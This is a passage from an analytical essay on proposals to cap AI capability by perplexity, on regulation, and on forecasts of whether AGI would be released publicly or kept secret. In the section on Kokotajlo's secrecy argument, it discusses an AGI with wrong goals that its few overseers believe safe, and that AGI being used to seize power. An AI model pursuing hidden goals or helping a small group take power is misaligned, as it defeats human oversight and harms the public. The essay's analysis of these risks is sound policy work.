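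The proposal leaves out most of what a working rule would need. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Pachocki had not specified the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. The later statement says the first test concerns monitoring but gives no passing score. It also does not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

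An AGI that only matched people might be well within a limit on how far AI can exceed human abilities. The public could then have AGI even if nobody built superintelligence. But if developers set the first threshold by a model's training score, that threshold might apply before anyone agreed that AGI existed.

### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The score depends only on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If these are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the log-perplexity is the average of their negative logarithms:

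*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

The perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. Lower is better for both numbers.

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. Their product is 1%, and the fourth root of that is about 32%, which is the model's typical probability for a correct token. The perplexity is the inverse of this probability, about 3.2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. The log-perplexity is 1.15. A better model might give the same tokens 50%, 50%, 80% and 50%. Its typical probability is 56%, its perplexity is 1.8 and its log-perplexity is 0.58.

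OpenAI tests its models on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of their training data. The table shows its published scores after a conversion that assumes OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
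| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Solving long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Developers can measure perplexity before they turn a model into a product, so a limit based on it could apply long before release. Qubit explains that companies can make a model look better than it is on an ordinary benchmark by preparing it for the tasks, but that this doesn't work for perplexity. Perplexity can also keep falling as models improve, even after they have nearly mastered other benchmarks.

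The link between score and dangerous abilities is much less certain. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which score. He expects new ones between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. A threshold there would be a precaution against unknown abilities, not a measured boundary between safe and dangerous models.

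Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of the progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason before answering. A limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of that progress. If developers agreed on a limit now, they could keep a model's score within it and still make the model more dangerous by other means. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would have to detect such improvements.

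Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log-loss of 80, but one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 80. The first model scores 0.8 per token and the second scores 1.0. This difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5's score and the score at which OpenAI saw new hacking and mathematical abilities. Dividing the total by the length of the original text instead of the number of tokens solves this problem, but companies would still have to use the same text.

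Microsoft showed that a direct comparison is possible by running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission and the same way of splitting text. The result was 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said was close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But the data is OpenAI's private code, so most outsiders can't check either result.

Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, since some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model. If the lowest possible score were 0.60, the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error (0.08 out of 0.39). An equal drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error that remained (0.08 out of 0.16). Pachocki warns in Mint's *What is perplexity metric* that near the minimum, smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Evenly spaced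 limits would then allow increasingly large leaps.

These problems make perplexity a poor measure of danger on its own, but it could still be an early sign that a model is about to become much more capable. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural measure to track and to base limits on, and thezvi wants every frontier company to publish its scores. Comparing each model's score with those of the same company's earlier models is enough for this purpose.

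### Never built, restricted or public

Outside limits could lead developers to never build AGI, to build it but let only a few people use it, or to sell it to everyone with safeguards. The table shows which of these outcomes each measure could affect.

| Measure | Could it stop a company from building AGI? | Could it limit internal use? | Could it keep AGI from the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used in June | No | Partly, by barring foreign staff | Yes |
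| EU AI Act | Not directly | Mostly not | Yes, in the EU |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No, they mainly require disclosure | No |
| White House accord | Only if companies choose to stop | Only if companies choose to limit it | Only if companies choose to withhold it |
| Amodei's proposed law | Yes, until safeguards improve | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Yes, if AGI lies beyond a threshold and developers comply | Not specified | Yes, by preventing its development |
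| Casar–Sanders bill | Yes, if the AGI counts as superintelligent | Yes, for the same systems | Yes, for the same systems |

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Casar arguing that the US must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban on development would keep such a system from the company as well as the public. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects even a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states might build the technology first and people would lose its benefits.

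OpenAI's position partly overlaps with Casar's. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future, and they asked every frontier company to make the same commitment. But they also think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they leave it to developers and society to decide when control is at risk. A legal ban would take that decision away from the companies.

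Existing rules make the middle result the easiest to reach. An official who worries about an AGI can restrict sales more easily than research, and the developer can keep using the model. The public might then face the effects of a system that it can't use or examine. Amodei's rules would make this less likely, because they would also restrict internal use of a model if that use were too dangerous. They would still allow a company to use a model under close supervision while withholding it from customers.

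Safeguards make the third result possible, as they did for GPT-6 Astra. A law could even make public release easier if it specified what companies' safeguards had to achieve. Anthropic had no such standard to meet when the government objected to Fable 5 in June. Under Amodei's proposal, however, victims could still sue a developer that had followed all the rules, so fear of liability could keep a model private even after regulators had approved it.

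### Objections and replies

Critics worry about who would hold the power to block a model. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. A government could use this power to punish a company it disliked, or to keep the best AI for its own agencies. But the US government already has much of this power, as it showed in June. A law with published standards and a right of appeal would leave officials less discretion than an unexplained order. The law would also have to cover the government's own use of AI, or it could concentrate power further.

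Others doubt that anyone could enforce the limits. A company could train a model past an agreed score and report the result of an older one, or make its improvements in later training. Evaluators inside the company could look for both kinds of cheating, which is why Amodei considers them essential to any agreement. They would have more trouble deciding whether a safeguard was good enough, which OpenAI concedes will take some judgement. An agreement also wouldn't bind companies that refuse to join. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept a shared limit on perplexity.

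The proposals come from the two companies with the most to gain from weaker competition. Some readers dismissed Amodei's September essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share listing. Le Pogam argued that only established companies could afford the lawyers that such rules would require. Lawfare noted that in an earlier essay Amodei had repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller companies that are not at the frontier. Lighter rules would protect firms that stay small, but not a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders.

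A limit on capability could help such a newcomer. If the leading companies had to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70, a company at 0.82 could keep improving until it caught up. A waiting period, by contrast, delays every company near the frontier by the same number of days, so the leader can keep its lead. Incumbents would therefore benefit more from fixed compliance costs than from the limits themselves.

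The objection that has most influenced Trump is that a slowdown would let China win. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reported that Trump rejected Amodei's September plan, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese state media also attacked the plan, calling it an attempt to keep China down and preserve American dominance. So the two governments whose cooperation Amodei's third step needs most were both hostile to the plan at first, though they have since agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents.

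Amodei's answer is to slow China as well. He wants Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and he also wants to block Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans had to wait three months with each new model, two models would use up a six-month lead, unless the export controls delayed China about as much or the wait hardly slowed research. The plan therefore depends heavily on controls that have so far failed to stop Chinese developers from following closely.

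If Chinese developers caught up and published their models' weights, American limits could not keep AGI from the public. People could use those models while American companies were still waiting for permission to release theirs.

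## Forecasts of a public or a secret AGI

Most published forecasts of AGI predict when it will exist or when a company will announce it, but not whether the public will be able to use it. A few small forecasts cover access or secrecy. Kokotajlo argues that a company would probably hide AGI for months. Others, including Altman, expect progress to be so gradual that AGI would reach customers much as earlier models did.

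### What the best-known forecasts measure

The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has the easier criteria. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn to explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

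The harder question requires a system to pass four tests. Manifold's play-money market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies them. The system must pass as human for two hours while exchanging text, images and audio with judges trying to expose it as a machine. Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it must assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari. It must average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on its first try.

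A demonstration, a credible statement from the developer, or a vote by the question's author and two AI experts can settle the harder question. The official date is the first day a talk, paper or press release describes the system to the public. A company could therefore settle the question with a report and a video of the robot, without ever letting an outsider use the model. If it built the system in January and hid it until October, the official date would be October, so these forecasts can't show how long a company is likely to keep AGI secret.

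In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. A year earlier, the medians were 17 October 2027 and June 2033. Between those dates, the median for the weakly general system moved later, to 30 May 2028 in June 2026, and then earlier again.

Forecasters also gave a 25% chance that the weakly general system would be dated before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some may expect the site to decide later that an existing model qualifies, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

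The Forecasting Research Institute comes closer to measuring access, because its definition of AGI requires a system that is on the market and reasonably affordable, and more than half of its panel must agree that such a system exists. In the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

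The dates assume that the event happens, so they make AGI look nearer than the panel thinks it is. Combining the experts' two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 20% chance by 2039. The 20% chance that the event does not happen would include both a failure to build AGI and a world in which a company built AGI but kept it, or sold it for far more than human labour costs.

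The panel may also underestimate the pace of progress. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. This is only weak evidence about AGI, which requires much more than software skills.

Some betting markets on AGI depend only on whether a company announces it. In late 2025, The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in 2026. *Forecasting AGI* describes a similar market, which pays out if OpenAI or an official representative announces that the company has created AGI. It warns that OpenAI might do so as marketing, so the price could overstate the chance of real AGI. It is also unclear whether a remark like Brockman's at the Astra launch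 would count, because he is OpenAI's president but said he was speaking for himself.

### Forecasts that cover access or secrecy

Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* requires that outside customers be able to use the model. It uses a definition by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare a model with a well-educated adult in ten equally weighted areas, including reasoning, memory and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%. A model must score above 95% to count, so one that scored zero in one area would not qualify even with perfect scores in the other nine.

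Around the end of 2025, traders gave a public release of AGI a 12% chance before 2027, 44% before 2030 and 70% before 2035. Only a handful of people had traded, and they used play money, so the prices are rough. Under the rules, a model sold only to vetted customers would also count, though that falls short of public release.

In *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known*, the Metaculus user uganda asked when historians will decide the first AGI came online, measured in hours before the public learned of it. This gap measures how long the developer keeps the AGI secret, not how long customers wait to use it. The median forecast was 1,207 hours (about 50 days). The middle half of the forecast ran from about 9 days to about 7 months, and forecasters gave a 17% chance to a gap of more than 10,000 hours (about 14 months).

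The median is well below the three to nine months that Kokotajlo considers typical for new abilities. But only 60 people had answered, apparently in late 2024. They also have little reason to update their answers, because nobody will learn for at least half a century who was right.

Another small play-money market, Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI*, assumes that the public eventually gets AGI. In 2024, traders gave an 88% chance that the AGI's name and existence would leak before the official announcement, and a 61% chance that people would still disagree about whether it was AGI more than a month after outsiders began to use it.

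### The release sequence in *AI 2027*

The most detailed forecast of how a company might release AGI is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its competitors and uses each new model to build the next. The authors present it as one plausible future.

| Step in *AI 2027* | Date in the scenario | Closest event by December 2026 |
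|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain uses Agent-1 for its own research, then sells it as rivals match its older model | Late 2025 to early 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic used new models internally before selling them |
| It sells Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper | Late 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol matched the original Astra on one index at a fifth of its API price |
| It keeps Agent-2 for research and cites the model's dangers as the reason | January 2027 | Anthropic kept Model 2 internal but described it in a public report |
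| It builds Agent-3, which codes better than the best people, and uses it internally | March 2027 | No company has shown an equivalent |
| It announces AGI and sells Agent-3-mini, a smaller and cheaper version | July 2027 | Brockman said he thought AGI had arrived, and OpenAI sold Astra, its largest GPT-6 model |
| It uses Agent-4 internally until a leaked memo alerts the public | September to October 2027 | No known equivalent |

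*AI 2027* forecasts both a public AGI and a secret one. In its scenario, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini to the public about four months after building Agent-3, but keeps the stronger version to itself. Agent-3-mini is still better than a typical OpenBrain employee, so many people would call it AGI. Two months after that release, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does the company's research far faster.

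In early 2026, the scenario's writers graded its predictions for the first time, covering those for 2025. Measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's speed, while most of the broader descriptions were on schedule. At that pace, the public AGI that the scenario places in July 2027 would arrive around September 2028. The grading did not cover the release decisions in the table, which mostly come after 2025.

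*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the forecasters have since slightly shortened their timelines and become somewhat more confident in them. Its forecast centres on an automated coder, a system so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That milestone depends on how useful the system is inside the company, so the company could reach it without releasing the system to the public.

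The scenario's early steps fit 2026 fairly well. Companies used new models internally first, and a cheap model nearly caught up with an expensive one. But these were also the easiest steps to predict, since both had happened before.

The largest difference is that OpenAI sold Astra itself, while OpenBrain sells only a smaller version of Agent-3. Competition may explain this. OpenBrain has a lead of months, but in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google overtook one another within weeks, so a company that withheld its largest model would have lost customers sooner than OpenBrain would. The most secretive steps also come in 2027, when OpenBrain's models do most of its research, so the events of 2026 don't yet show whether the forecast is right about them.

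### Why Kokotajlo expects secrecy

Kokotajlo's post for the AI Futures Project starts from the premise that a company could train an AGI before 2030. He argues that the company could keep the AGI secret because the AGI could do much of the research, so few people would need to know about it. The company's leaders would want secrecy because they would fear a backlash, their rivals and a shutdown.

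He also expects the US government to help. If the leaders didn't tell the president, an employee could warn the White House, which might stop the project. If they told the president first and asked for help protecting the technology from China, the president would be more likely to see that employee as a traitor. The president would also lack the expertise to judge whether the system was safe, and would hesitate to consult many outside experts because any of them could leak.

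Kokotajlo's main historical example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He writes that its leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. Stalin nevertheless knew more about it than Congress did. A project can therefore keep its own country's public and legislature uninformed without keeping much secret from its main rival.

The Manhattan Project also shows that a handful of people may judge an enormous risk. Some of its physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, and a small group did the calculations and decided it was safe. Kokotajlo expects similar arguments over AGI, but with fewer calculations and more speculation, because researchers can't predict a model's goals the way physicists can predict a rocket's path. He thinks the most likely result is a system with the wrong goals that its few overseers believe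 is safe. Even if it had the right goals, those overseers could use it to take power.

The analogy is limited because the Manhattan Project was a wartime government programme with no product to sell, while AI companies need revenue and recruit from one another. Metaculus forecasters gave an 87% chance that a for-profit company will build the first AGI, and an 11% chance that its developer will be part of a government project. But a company can keep one model secret while selling another, so having customers doesn't rule out Kokotajlo's prediction.

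Kokotajlo used to oppose openness. He feared that announcing progress would make rivals race harder, and that the winner would be whoever neglected safety or used AGI to seize power. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. He had also hoped that well-meaning people could be trusted with the power if they built AGI first, but he now believes that even they would be tempted to abuse it.

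He had also treated openness as a single scale from complete secrecy to publishing the weights. He now proposes a compromise in which the public knows about the system but does not get the weights. Once models reached an agreed benchmark score, companies would publish the best results of their internal systems. They would also publish their safety cases and keep them up to date, and employees could criticise them publicly without asking for permission.

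He accepts that this would let some dangerous people learn things sooner, but he thinks opening the models to outside researchers could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much expert effort to checking them. He is less sure of these proposals than of the problem. Even without access to AGI, the public would know enough to demand or oppose it.

A few months of secrecy would matter most if AI improved very quickly in that time. The median Metaculus forecast is that superintelligence will arrive 28 months after weakly general AI, but forecasters give a 25% chance that the gap will be less than eight and a half months. In that case, a company that kept its AGI secret for nine months could reach superintelligence before the public heard of either.

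### How 2026 bears on the secrecy argument

Companies were more open in 2026 than one would expect from Kokotajlo's argument. Anthropic and OpenAI announced the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and Astra before selling those models or comparable ones, and Anthropic described Model 2, which it had no plans to sell.

Their leaders also drew attention to the dangers that Kokotajlo expected them to hide, and Amodei asked for laws that could delay his own company's models. OpenAI told the White House about Astra's delay, as Kokotajlo would have predicted, but it also told the public.

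This counts against the idea that companies hide every important advance. It doesn't refute his prediction about AGI, because none of the disclosed models could replace most of the companies' researchers, so the companies had less to gain from secrecy. Announcing a model that could replace those researchers would also be more likely to bring a government shutdown.

The type of ability also affects whether a company discloses it. Anthropic and OpenAI needed help from the owners of vulnerable software, who couldn't repair flaws they didn't know about. No outsider has to fix anything when a model becomes better at designing its successor. OpenAI was slower to disclose the trouble it had with its long-horizon model.

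An AGI that was successfully kept secret would not appear in the public evidence. Leaks make a long secret less likely, but an employee who reported a secret AGI would probably need records of its work to persuade anyone, because the public has heard many exaggerated claims about AI.

If a company promptly disclosed a model that did most of its research, that would be much stronger evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast. California's disclosure rules make complete secrecy harder, but officials could know about a model long before the public does.

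### The case for an ordinary product launch

Altman gave an optimistic version of the opposing forecast in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He described progress towards superintelligence as a smooth curve that looks dramatic only from a distance. Once researchers had solved alignment, he wanted to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting one person, company or country control too much of it. As OpenAI's chief executive, he can influence whether this happens, but he also has a commercial reason to promise it.

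Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024 that AGI would not be an event in which someone discovers a secret and switches on a machine. If he is right, there may be no single discovery for a company to hide. Each model would be a little better than the one before, and the company would sell it for the same reasons.

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no test would show that a company had AGI as clearly as the first atomic test showed that the bomb worked. They expect AGI's economic effects to depend on years of product development and changes in how people work. If a model's value comes mainly from wide use, a company that hid it would give up much of that value, though Kapoor and Narayanan don't predict that a company will release AGI promptly.

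Competition strengthens this case, since a company gains little from secrecy when its rivals have similar models. Cheaper models can also do much of the work of expensive ones, which reduces the value of keeping a small lead. Forecasters haven't agreed on a likely winner. On a small question shown beside Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, they gave Alphabet (Google's parent company) 33%, Anthropic 26% and OpenAI 22%. However, uncertainty about who will win doesn't rule out a large lead for the winner.

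The releases of 2026 mostly followed this pattern. People were still arguing about whether Astra was AGI while subscribers were already using it.

Progress that is gradual inside a company can look sudden to its customers, who see only the models it releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, it grows by about half in 75 days. If AI research sped up until task length doubled every month, the next model after 75 days could do tasks about 5.5 times as long.

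Kokotajlo and the people who expect an ordinary launch disagree mainly about whether the leading company could pull far ahead of its rivals once AI can do AI research.

### Estimating the chance of public access

One way to compare these views is to break the question into steps. Suppose a company builds a system that matches people across most cognitive work. For the public to be able to use it within a year, four things must happen in that time:

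- The company discloses the system (*D*), whether or not it calls it AGI.
- The system passes the company's safety tests (*T*), with safeguards if necessary.
- No government or shared safety limit blocks its release for the rest of the year (*N*).
- The company decides that the system is worth selling to the public (*W*).

The chance of public access is the product of four conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

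*P*(access) = *P*(*D*) × *P*(*T* given *D*) × *P*(*N* given *D* and *T*) × *P*(*W* given *D*, *T* and *N*)

Only the first step's value is based on a forecast, and that forecast is rough. A year is 8,760 hours, so the answers to uganda's question imply a 75% to 83% chance that the public learns of AGI within a year. The other values in the table and all the ranges are illustrative. The last two columns show the overall chance when one step's value changes and the other three keep their middle values.

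| Step | Low value | Middle value | High value | Overall chance at the low value | Overall chance at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 50% | 80% | 95% | 31% | 58% |
| Passes safety tests | 60% | 80% | 95% | 37% | 58% |
| Not blocked | 75% | 90% | 98% | 41% | 53% |
| Worth selling | 40% | 85% | 95% | 23% | 55% |

With the middle values, the overall chance that the public gets access is 49% (0.80 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85). Each step looks likely to succeed, but all four have to. The chance would be 9% if every step had its low value and 84% if every step had its high value.

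The estimate of whether the system is worth selling changes the overall chance the most, from 23% to 55%, because it has the widest range. The range is wide because the 2026 releases show little about a model that could replace a company's researchers. Raising any single step by ten percentage points adds only five or six points to the overall chance, so a reader who thinks companies will always want to sell AGI has more reason to worry about disclosure and safety tests.

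The steps also affect one another. A company that thinks AGI is too valuable to sell has less reason to disclose it. A very rapid advance would leave less time for safety tests and give governments more reason to intervene. Disclosure can lead officials to block a model, since they can't easily stop one they haven't heard of.

Ignoring these connections can give the wrong answer. Suppose a close, gradual race and a rapid advance by one company are equally likely. In the close race, each of the four steps has a 95% chance of success, so the public gets access about 81% of the time. In the rapid advance, the chances are 65%, 65%, 85% and 75%, so the public gets access about 27% of the time. The overall chance of public access is the average, about 54%.

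Averaging each step across the two cases gives the middle values in the table, which multiply to 49%. The five-point difference is small compared with the gap between 81% and 27%. Evidence about which kind of race is under way would therefore improve the forecast more than a better estimate of any one step.
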